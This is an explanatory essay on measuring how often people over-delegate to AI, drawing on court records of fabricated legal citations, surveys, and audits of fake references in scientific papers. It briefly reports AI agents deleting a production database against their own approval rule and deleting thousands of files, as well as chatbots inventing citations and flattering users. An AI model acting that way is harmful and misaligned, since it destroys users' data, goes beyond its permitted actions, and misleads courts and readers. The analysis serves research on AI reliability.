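# Measuring the base rate of over-delegation to AI systems

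## What over-delegation is and what its base rate would measure

Over-delegation means letting an AI system work with less checking than its reliability on the task calls for. It may happen when a lawyer files a chatbot's citations without looking them up, when a programmer gives a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code by itself) free access to a company's live systems, or when a driver stops watching the road because the car is steering. The base rate of over-delegation is the share of delegations of a given kind that are over-delegations.

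Most people know over-delegation from cases that ended badly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and Judge Castel sanctioned them both (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*). In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). In February 2024 a Ford using partial automation in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's system was Level 2, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*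 (2026) lists the Ford driver's overreliance on automation among its findings.

None of this shows how often people over-delegate. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many briefs lawyers drafted with ChatGPT that spring and checked properly, or how many hours drivers spent in the same car with their eyes on the road. More anecdotes do not supply those figures. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which added one known case but no information about the rate.

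### How much freedom is too much

Delegation includes more than handing a job to an agent. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 study, counts it as delegation when a person adopts an AI's answer, including by leaving the output unrevised. It classes asking for ideas or code snippets and then editing or discarding them as consultation. By this definition, pasting chatbot text into a brief and using an agent that deletes files are both delegation.

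Whether a delegation goes too far depends on the system's reliability, the cost of an error and the cost of looking. A simple rule puts them together. Let *p* be the chance that the AI errs, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *c* the cost of the check. The task warrants checking when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes much the same ingredients in words. It calls for trust that matches the system's true capabilities, which amounts to knowing *p*. The task properties it lists include criticality (how bad failure would be), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) and verifiability (how hard and costly it is to validate the result). Its examples of irreversible acts include deleting a database and sending an external email, but not drafting one.

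Legal citations show how the rule works with a real error rate. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to successive free ChatGPT models and found that GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. If a look-up always exposes a fake, *d* is 1, and checking is worthwhile when the lawyer's loss from a fake citation in a filed brief would be more than about 15 times the burden of a look-up (1 ÷ 0.0657). A look-up takes minutes and a sanctions hearing takes much longer, so checking is clearly worthwhile.

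For other tasks, the same rule favours letting the system work unsupervised, and users seem to know this. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose AI agent, students gave the agent wide autonomy to retrieve files and make plans but demanded confirmation before it sent an email.

Whether someone has over-delegated depends on how reliable the system actually is, whatever the user believes. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research in *Mata*, testified that he thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He tried to look up one of the decisions, failed to find it, and still put it before the court. His belief explains why he over-delegated, but a base rate would count his case whether or not he was to blame. It would not count every use of AI. Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and faulted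 the lawyers for abandoning their duty to ensure that filings are accurate.

Over-delegation is also separate from error and harm. A driver who stares at the dashboard screen for ten seconds on an empty motorway has over-delegated, even if they get home safely. Someone who checks with due care but misses a subtle mistake has not. PocketOS got its data back within days, which reduced the damage but doesn't affect whether there was over-delegation. Older research on automation often includes the outcome in its definitions. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for the tendency, definitions of complacency generally require both monitoring below some normative rate and a resulting performance failure. Over-delegation requires only the first, so a count of complacency in that sense would miss people who monitored too little but had no failure.

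The definition can be awkward to apply to a real case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the PocketOS agent as working on a staging task (in a test copy of the system) with a broadly scoped access token that also opened the live data. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent's own rules barred destructive commands without explicit approval, but it ran one without asking. Nobody at PocketOS told it to delete anything. If a written rule was poor protection given how agents behaved in early 2026, leaving that token within the agent's reach was over-delegation. Crane blames the industry's missing safeguards, and two careful people classifying such cases could well disagree about this one.

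### Unchecked use can be right

The table sorts 100,000 delegations by whether the task warranted checking and whether the person checked. The counts are invented round numbers.

| | Task warrants checking | Task does not warrant checking |
|---|---|---|
| Person checks | Appropriate checking: 20,000 | Under-delegation: 20,000 |
| Person does not check | Over-delegation: 10,000 | Reasonable unchecked use: 50,000 |

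In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and its neglect or underuse *disuse*. Over-delegation is misuse of an AI system. Under-delegation is similar to disuse but milder, because the person does use the system but checks its work more than the harm from errors would justify. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how that affects human performance, which is close to Crane's complaint about his suppliers.

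Under-delegation is a real problem. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, paraphrase a Reddit user who watches over most of an agent's actions and finds that the work takes several times longer than doing it alone. With older decision aids, too little trust may even be the more common mistake. People should rely on an imperfect alarm system whenever it is better at detection than they are, but *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that in most studies they do not, and that a person and an alarm together often perform worse than the alarm alone. Alarms are very different from chatbots, so the finding may not carry over, but it is still a good reason not to count every unchecked output as a mistake.

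### Numerator, denominator and unit of count

The base rate of over-delegation is the number of over-delegations divided by the number of all delegations of the same kind. In the invented table, it is 10,000 out of 100,000, or 10%. Two other fractions from the same table could easily be mistaken for it. People left 60% of all delegations unchecked, and they skipped a third of the checks that the tasks warranted (10,000 of 30,000). Quoting the 60% as the base rate would overstate it sixfold. This mistake is easy to make because a log can show whether a person checked, but deciding whether they should have checked requires judging error rates and stakes.

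The fraction also depends on whether we count people, sessions, actions, documents, miles or minutes. *Mata* involved one filing, two lawyers and seven decisions that the airline's counsel could not find. Even the number of people who over-delegated to AI is debatable, because Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the filing, read it only for style and misplaced his trust in a colleague of more than 25 years, not in an AI system.

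The same data can give very different rates depending on the unit counted. The legal drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues produced over 8,000 citations from eight models, or roughly ten per document. If each of ten citations has a 6.57% chance of being fake, independently of the others, the chance that a document contains at least one fake is 1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰, or about 49%. Fakes probably cluster in some documents, which would lower that figure, but "7% of citations" and "nearly half of documents" could describe the same set of documents. Similarly, if every driver looks away from the road for too long on one trip in fifty, the rate is 2% of trips and 100% of drivers.

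### From behaviour to known case

Between an over-delegation and a headline several other things have to happen:

known cases = delegations × share left unchecked when the task warranted checking × chance that the AI erred × chance that someone noticed the error × chance that someone recorded it

The second factor is the base rate, the share of all delegations that are over-delegations. Each later factor is a probability that applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so the third is the error rate among over-delegations, which may differ from the system's overall error rate. The ascertainment fraction is the share of real events that a given record captures. For over-delegations, it is the product of the last three factors.

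The next table continues the invented example in scenario A and sets a second invented scenario beside it.

| Step | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Over-delegations | 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| The AI erred | 500 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Someone noticed | 50 (10%) | 25 (50%) |
| Someone recorded it | 5 (10%) | 5 (20%) |

In scenario A, 10,000 over-delegations lead to five known cases, an ascertainment fraction of one in 2,000. In scenario B, 1,000 over-delegations also lead to five known cases. A reader who sees only the five cases cannot tell which scenario produced them.

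Losses on this scale are ordinary in epidemiology, where researchers draw the chain as a pyramid with the recorded cases at the tip. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* describes the tip as the patients who sought care, got the right diagnosis and had a doctor or laboratory report it. An Australian study, *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, likewise splits the recorded share into doctor visits, laboratory tests, test sensitivity and completeness of reporting. In Saint Lucia, *Estimating the Burden of Acute Gastrointestinal Illness* estimated that there were 12,120 illnesses in a year when laboratories recorded eight, a ratio of 1,515 to one. The health ministry's count of patients reported with symptoms of much the same illness that year was about 2,000, some 250 times the laboratory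 count.

*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* notes that infections are especially likely to be undercounted when they cause no symptoms or clear up by themselves. Over-delegation is similarly easy to miss when the AI happens to be right, and such cases make up 95% of over-delegation in scenario A.

For AI systems, there is some evidence on the later links, and it suggests that they are weak and uneven. The errors in *Mata* came to light because an opponent had a strong reason to look up the cases, and the court then searched for them too. An internal memo has no opponent to check it. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users scenarios of agents departing from their wishes, and the failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The users' unprompted recall was poor. When asked beforehand for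 an example of their own, only 36 described a specific failure. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery and apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it. Across the 23 types of failure, the number of Reddit reports was almost uncorrelated with the number of participants who had experienced each type (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). These figures are rough, since only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they concern agents' failures rather than users' lapses. They still suggest that public complaints are a poor measure of frequency.

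Whether an incident is recorded also depends on whether it happens to be publicized. The AI Incident Database based its PocketOS entry on three press reports, at least two of which trace back to Crane's own social media post, so the entry would probably not exist if he hadn't posted. Even counts of fatal crashes may be incomplete. The NTSB concluded that federal data on crashes under partial automation are likely incomplete, partly because manufacturers learn of crashes late and differ in what they report.

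The number of known cases can also change while people behave as before. If the error rate in scenario A dropped from 5% to 1%, known cases would fall from five to one. The base rate might fall too, because a more reliable system warrants less checking, so some of the 10,000 would now count as reasonable without anyone changing a habit. But operators also tend to watch highly reliable automation less closely, which could push the base rate up. A base rate therefore applies only to a particular system, task and date.

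The kinds of evidence enter this chain at different points. Court records contain only cases that passed through every link. In a full audit of a document collection, auditors look up every reference themselves, so they don't depend on someone happening to notice and record an error. They still find only errors that survived, and miss over-delegations whose output was correct. Product logs show whether a user let an agent act without approval, but not whether the action needed checking. Driver monitoring also observes the behaviour itself, and it is clear how much checking is needed because the rules of partial automation require the driver to watch all the time. Surveys measure the same link by asking people about their own checking. Planted-error tests insert a known error or dangerous request, which fixes the chance of an AI error at one, and measure how often the person catches it.

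## Court records: filings with fabricated citations against all AI-assisted filings

A fabricated citation (a reference to a case or publication that does not exist) appears in court records only after someone has filed it, someone else has noticed it, and a judge has written about it. Journalists and at least one federal appeals court take their totals of these cases from a single list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris.

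### How Charlotin builds the list

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions by courts and tribunals, not filings. A decision qualifies if the judge did more than mention AI in passing and concluded, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material an AI system made up. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the AI use, which he calls a judgment call. He warns that he does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. If opposing counsel spots a fake citation and the other side withdraws the brief, there may be no decision to list.

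Each row is one decision, however many people or documents it involved, so *Mata v. Avianca* takes up a single row. A few rows don't concern litigants. In one, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that don't exist.

Of the fifty newest entries on Charlotin's page in early May 2026, 46 came from US courts. Of those 46, 38 involved something wholly fabricated, usually a case, six involved only real cases that were misquoted or misdescribed, and two gave no details. Fourteen of the 46 credit Jesse Schaefer or Robert Freund as the source, so whether a US decision gets onto the list depends partly on what these two volunteers happen to read.

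The list also leans towards federal courts, which issued 34 of the 46 US decisions, even though state and municipal courts handle over 90% of US civil litigation (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). It seems far more likely that fewer state court cases reach the list than that people in state courts use AI more carefully.

### The latest totals

Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted the entries.

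| Group | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| All countries | 2,184 |
| United States | 1,492 |
| US, pro se litigants (people in court without a lawyer) | 885 |
| US, lawyers | 587 |
| US, neither (experts, judges and others) | about 20 |
| All other countries together | 692 |

US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October.

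Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports a worldwide total of 712 on 29 December 2025, so the total tripled in under ten months. The pace within 2026 was fairly even. The list gained about 5.3 decisions a day between late December and mid-May, when it stood at 1,455, and about 5.0 a day from then until October. This may reflect a steady number of filings with fake citations, but it could equally reflect how many decisions judges choose to write and a few volunteers manage to collect.

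The most recent months also tend to be incomplete. On 18 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that Charlotin had identified 239 cases involving US lawyers. By October his file had 225 such cases dated 2023 to 2025, which would leave only 14 for the first seven weeks of 2026, or two a week. The 2026 average was about nine a week. Unless the court counted differently, dozens of decisions from January and February were added to the list after the court checked it.

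### Most entries did not end in a fine

The database includes cases in which the judge imposed no sanction, although people sometimes describe it as a list of sanctions. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, Vaquill found 116 (20%) marked as involving a professional sanction and 158 (27%) with a dollar figure above $1. The dollar figures include awards of the other side's legal fees as well as penalties, and their median is $3,000. Since the two groups may overlap, between 27% and 47% of the entries had at least one of the two. In the rest, the judge might have issued a warning, struck out the brief, or ordered the lawyer to explain why a sanction should not follow, and some of those orders will lead to sanctions later.

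Pro se litigants rarely have to pay anything. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 whom US courts had fined since mid-2023. None of the 27 pro se entries from US courts on Charlotin's page in early May shows a monetary penalty, and 16 include a warning. At least eight of the 18 lawyers in the same batch had to pay a penalty or costs.

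These proportions matter for a proposal that Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) attributes to Oliver Roberts. He wants courts to report every AI-related sanction to their central administrative office, to get better data on how common the problem is. That would count sanctioned lawyers more completely, but it would miss nearly all pro se litigants and would not provide the total number of AI-assisted filings needed to calculate a rate.

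### How many pro se litigants draft with AI

The denominator is the number of AI-assisted filings, which no court tracks. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) provides the closest estimate for people without lawyers. The study begins with about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed between the 2008 and 2025 fiscal years, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer (pro se) brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, 16.94% afterwards, and 22.30% in the last quarter of the data. The average number of pro se cases per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while cases brought by lawyers fell from 31,654 to 30,637.

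Before ChatGPT's release, the pro se share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterwards it grew by about three points a year, with no clear jump at the release itself, which fits a technology that spread gradually. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, and people who would not otherwise have sued did not necessarily use AI to draft their filings.

To look for AI more directly, Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 pro se complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Together these make up about 37% of federal civil filings, and both had seen especially large increases in self-representation. The study scored each complaint on three features common in AI prose:

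- sentences of unusually even length
- words that chatbots overuse
- a varied vocabulary

The study flagged a complaint if the complaint's combined score was equivalent to an average rank above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so the study subtracted the share of earlier complaints that passed the same threshold.

This left a net 13.9% of freely written complaints, 4.3% of those written on court forms, and 9.8% of the two kinds combined. With different thresholds, the figure for freely written complaints ranged from 10.3% to 15.4%. The quarterly rate of flagged complaints rose almost in step with ChatGPT's user numbers (a rank correlation of 0.94). The three features also appeared together in 8.3% of freely written complaints, up from 2.1%, which would be odd if people's writing had merely drifted.

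Cohen-Sasson calls this a proxy for visible AI drafting. It misses litigants who asked a chatbot for research or a translation and then wrote the complaint themselves. The 13.9% is also an average over almost three years of rising use, so it is probably too low for 2026.

The flagged complaints written after ChatGPT's release had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for unflagged ones from the same period. People who draft with AI therefore have more citations to check. The study counted these citations, which include statutes and regulations, but did not test whether they were real.

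Shah and Levy studied the same question by running a commercial AI-text detector on a random sample of 200 federal complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023, and the share rose to 3.5% the next year, 10.5% the year after and 18.0% in early 2026. The sample includes both pro se complaints and lawyers' complaints, but it over-represents lawyers' complaints because its source archive depends on uploads by attorneys, journalists and researchers. If pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the flagged share of their complaints in early 2026 would be above 18%.

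### How many lawyers draft with AI

Most of what we know about lawyers' use of AI comes from surveys by companies that sell them software or news. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its headline figure on more than 700 respondents. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of lawyers at firms used AI at least once a week and 47% used it three or more times, up from 27% a year earlier. In a survey of 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am (2026), 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31%, and 19% never used AI for legal work. People interested in AI are probably more likely to answer such surveys, which would inflate these estimates of AI use.

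A lawyer who uses AI every week may never use it to prepare a brief. Respondents to the 8am survey commonly used general-purpose tools to draft correspondence, do research and brainstorm. Some 42% used tools built specifically for legal work, and the figure for drafting documents with them was 49%. If that means 49% of those tools' users, about a fifth of all respondents drafted documents with them. Law360 lists court filings among the uses that grew by double digits, but does not report how many lawyers prepare them with AI.

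The survey and detector figures are far apart, at 83% of lawyers and 18% of complaints, but both could be right. A lawyer can use AI to find cases and then write every sentence personally. No text detector would catch this, but the filing could still contain a fabricated citation.

### Listed decisions per AI-assisted case

Federal cases in early 2026 can be roughly divided between pro se litigants and lawyers. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reported more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter. Among the 34 federal entries on Charlotin's page in early May, 20 involved pro se litigants and 14 involved lawyers. Splitting the 220 in the same proportions gives about 130 pro se cases and 90 lawyer cases. Another calculation gives a similar figure for lawyers. In the May batch, 14 of the 18 US lawyer entries were federal. If the same proportion holds for the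 361 US lawyer entries for 2026, about 90 a quarter are federal.

The table uses Cohen-Sasson's figures for the number of new cases. The pro se row takes the latest share, 22.3% of an average 37,765 cases a quarter, or about 8,400. The share of cases that are AI-assisted is the weakest input, so the table gives a low and a high value for each group. The high value for pro se litigants, 50%, is a guess, because no survey covers them. For lawyers, the low value is 18%, the share of complaints in which Shah and Levy's detector found AI text, and the high value is 83%, the share of lawyers who use AI for anything.

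| Group | New cases per quarter | Assumed AI-assisted | AI-assisted cases | Listed decisions | Decisions per 100 AI-assisted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro se, low AI use | 8,400 | 9.8% | 820 | 130 | 16 |
| Pro se, middle | 8,400 | 13.9% | 1,170 | 130 | 11 |
| Pro se, high AI use | 8,400 | 50% | 4,200 | 130 | 3 |
| Lawyers, low AI use | 30,600 | 18% | 5,500 | 90 | 1.6 |
| Lawyers, high AI use | 30,600 | 83% | 25,400 | 90 | 0.35 |

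The rate falls as we assume more AI use, because the same number of decisions is divided by more cases. It is somewhere around one in a hundred AI-assisted cases for lawyers and several times that for pro se litigants. Even if both groups used AI in 18% of their cases, the pro se rate would be about five times the lawyers' rate (8.6 against 1.6).

The difference between the groups is plausible. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in their paper on legal citations that people without lawyers often don't know that AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to the commercial databases lawyers use to look up cases. But the two groups' opponents and judges may differ in how closely they read filings, so part of the gap could come from differences in detection.

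The levels are much less secure than the comparison, because the numerator and denominator do not match in several ways.

Judges usually find fabricated citations in motions and briefs, while both estimates of AI use come from complaints. Someone who wrote the complaint without AI may have used ChatGPT for a motion six months later. For the second quarter of 2025, Shah and Levy counted an average of 22.5 docket entries in the first 180 days of a case with a lawyer. Many of those are court orders and routine notices, but if five per case were AI-assisted briefs, the rate would fall from 1.6 decisions per 100 cases to 0.3 per 100 briefs.

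Charlotin and Cohen-Sasson cover different sets of cases. Charlotin includes appeals, criminal cases and self-represented defendants, while Cohen-Sasson counts new civil cases and identifies only self-represented plaintiffs. Three of the 34 federal decisions from early May came from appeals courts, so their cases would not be among that quarter's new filings. The AI-flagged share comes from two categories of case, but the table applies it to all categories.

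The rate counts decisions by the date they were issued and filings by the date they were filed, but a judge's decision may come months after the filing. AI text in federal complaints tripled between 2024 and 2025, so if decisions lagged filings by a year at that pace, the correct denominator would be a third as large and the rate three times as high. The rate also depends on the period chosen. If about three-quarters of the 885 US pro se decisions are federal, dividing them by all the AI-assisted pro se cases since ChatGPT's release (at 13.9%) gives about 5 per 100, less than half the figure for early 2026.

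Some of these corrections raise the estimates and others lower them, and some are as large as the gap between the low and high assumptions. The order of magnitude may still hold for lawyers. For pro se litigants, the data fit anything from below 1 to above 20 listed decisions per 100 AI-assisted filings, depending on the unit of count and the period we choose.

### Working backwards from the models' error rate

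The division gives the number of known cases with fabricated citations per AI-assisted case. To estimate the share of people who did not check, we also need to know how often an unchecked filing would contain a fake citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) estimate this in *Who Checks the Citations?*, using a drafting experiment with free ChatGPT models. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

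About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models failed this test. The failure rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, an unchecked brief with ten citations has a 94% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-3.5 rate, 12% at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate.

Suppose that each AI-assisted case contains one brief with ten citations. Then

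listed decisions per AI-assisted case = share left unchecked × chance that an unchecked brief contains a fake × chance that a fake leads to a listed decision.

The next table shows the share left unchecked, found by solving this with the GPT-5.1 rate. That share is close to the base rate of over-delegation because nearly all of these filings warranted checking.

| Group | Decisions per 100 AI-assisted cases | Share unchecked if every fake led to a listed decision | Share unchecked if one fake in ten did |
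|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, high AI use | 0.35 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Lawyers, low AI use | 1.6 | 3% | 33% |
| Pro se, high AI use | 3 | 6% | 63% |
| Pro se, middle | 11 | 23% | over 100% |

The same court records are consistent with a base rate among lawyers of under 1% or of one third. The estimate depends more on the chance that a fabricated citation leads to a listed decision than on anything else in the table, and nobody has measured that chance.

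The impossible value in the last row suggests that at least one assumption behind it is wrong. If only 13.9% of pro se cases are AI-assisted, courts must be catching and recording at least about a quarter of the fakes. At the GPT-4o error rate, they would have to catch nearly all of them, and nearly every pro se litigant would have to skip checking. It seems more likely that pro se litigants were using AI in far more than 13.9% of cases by 2026, or that a typical case has several AI-drafted documents. The chance of at least one fake rises from 49% with one ten-citation brief to 97% with five.

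The error rate is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues modelled their prompts on documents that courts had already flagged for hallucinations. If those were unusually hard to draft, an everyday motion would contain fewer fabricated citations. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for something they do not support, which Charlotin's list also covers. Fabricated citations probably cluster in some briefs, so fewer than 49% of unchecked briefs would contain one.

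### Search changes what slips through

A model that searches a case-law database before it answers can drop any citation it can't find. Liu and colleagues tested how well this could work by planting errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and asking AI agents to find them. Four of the five models they ran in their main test system caught more than 80% of non-existent cases and mismatched names. Wrong page numbers were much harder to catch. Even GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them, partly because only commercial databases have the official page numbers for many decisions.

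If the drafting tool ran such checks, a brief that no person checked would contain far fewer invented cases. It could still misquote a real case or misstate what the court decided. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. That range is not comparable with the 6.57% because it covers whole answers and includes wrong statements about real cases.

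Among the 587 US lawyer entries, Vaquill found 117 in which the court or the lawyer named the tool. In about 57 of these, the tool was ChatGPT or another GPT model, and in 30 to 40 it was a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. We can't tell which kind of tool is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each.

Better tools could therefore shrink Charlotin's list even if people check as little as before. A change in models may also have already made the list longer. At ten citations per brief, switching from the best GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 would have quadrupled the number of unchecked briefs with a fake citation, even if users' habits had stayed the same.

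Unchecked filings that happen to be correct never show up as unchecked, because they look exactly like filings that someone checked line by line. At the GPT-5.1 rate, about half of all unchecked ten-citation briefs contain no fake citations, and at the GPT-4o rate, 88% contain none.

### No random scan of filings

Drawing filings at random and looking up every citation would avoid relying on what judges notice. Auditors have done this with scientific papers, but no one seems to have published such a scan of court filings. Liu and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 filings by tracking known cases, including Charlotin's. Shah and Levy drew a random sample but tested it only for AI text, leaving hallucinated citations to future work.

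Legal citations are hard to verify automatically. When Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, had no match for 2,854 of them. Anyone who relied on that archive alone would therefore find about a tenth of the citations suspicious, even though the briefs were written before ChatGPT. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports the same problem with model-generated citations. Legal citations were unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones, so the measured rate of fabrication depended heavily on how the study classified the unverifiable ones.

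AI checkers are not yet good enough to replace a person using a commercial database. About 59% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged in the planted-error excerpts were false alarms. Half of those excerpts contained an error, and the proportion of false alarms would be higher in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer. Human mistakes would also have to be separated from AI errors. The agents found more than ten genuine typos in the old briefs, such as a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

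A small scan by hand would still be feasible. Shah and Levy's sample for early 2026 contains 36 complaints with AI-generated text, and a law librarian could look up every citation in them. If four contained a fake, the estimate would be 11% of such complaints, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 25%. The interval is wide, but unlike every figure in the tables above, the estimate would not depend on whether anyone had noticed the fakes.

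## Full audits of scientific papers for references that do not exist

Auditors of scientific papers check every reference in an archive or a random sample, so they know the total, which court records don't provide. They also find fabrications that a list of known cases would nearly all miss. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in May 2026 that their audit of biomedical papers had found 2,810 with at least one fabricated reference. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where a co-author works. A list of corrections and retractions would therefore have included about 45 of the 2,810.

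A reference to a paper that does not exist is good evidence that nobody checked the reference. As with legal citations, looking up a reference is so quick that nearly every one from a chatbot is worth checking.

### Counting the excess over the level before ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three archives of preprints and working papers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, where they took a random 10% of recent peer-reviewed articles. They left out references without a title and processed the rest in three steps, with matching rules that appear in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*:

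1. A program searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of publications. It accepted small differences in spelling, and also any case where the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one. This step matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed news articles, reports and other non-academic sources from the remainder and extracted garbled titles again. After a second search, 1.54% of references were still unmatched.
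3. The program looked for these on Google Scholar. A reference passed if the work itself turned up or if at least three records cited the same title. One record would not be enough, because a fabricated reference can acquire a Google Scholar entry from the very paper that cites it.

Some real references also fail all three steps, for instance because the title is a translation or the journal is obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not treat every unmatched reference as fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they took November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the baseline and counted only the excess:

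fabrication rate in a month = unmatched share in that month − unmatched share in November 2022

They calculated this with a regression that also adjusts for the journals and conferences cited, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals is not counted as fabrication. As a made-up example, if 0.1% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.4% are now, the fabrication rate is 0.3%. Three-quarters of today's unmatched references would then be fabrications, although the method cannot identify which ones.

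| Archive | Papers | References | Fabrication rate, August 2025 | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly count for PubMed Central is too large to come from the sample alone, so it must be an estimate for the whole collection. Zhao and colleagues extended the trends to December and estimated that the four archives had 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

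The method assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed at their 2022 level. If real references became harder to match after that, the excess would include some of them. To test this, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and the share they judged fabricated was broadly in line with the estimates. AI use seems to explain much of the rise. Fabrication rates were higher in arXiv subfields where a text detector found more AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers with more detected AI writing also had higher rates.

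The rate rose fastest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors first used chatbots to polish their prose, and that fabricated references multiplied once AI search tools and AI research assistants began supplying citations.

### Many papers with a few fabrications each

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that fabricated references came mainly from a handful of authors who let a chatbot write everything. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. The corresponding increases in PubMed Central were 1.4 and 0.02 points. The share of heavily affected papers rose more on SSRN, where the two increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points.

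Editors and moderators remove only some of the fabrications. Among manuscripts that arXiv rejected, 2.2% of references were fabricated by August 2025, several times the rate among those it accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references in submissions get past moderation. They also found the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabrications remained.

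The 85.3% applies only to papers that journals accepted. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, fewer than half had appeared elsewhere by December 2025. If journals tend to reject careless papers, they stop more fabrications than the 85.3% suggests. An audit of published papers therefore underestimates how often authors submit references without checking them.

### A second audit of PubMed Central finds far fewer

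Topaz and colleagues audited the 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database gives each paper it lists. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their system fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the paper. If the two did not match, the system searched four databases for the cited work and classed the reference as fabricated if none had it.

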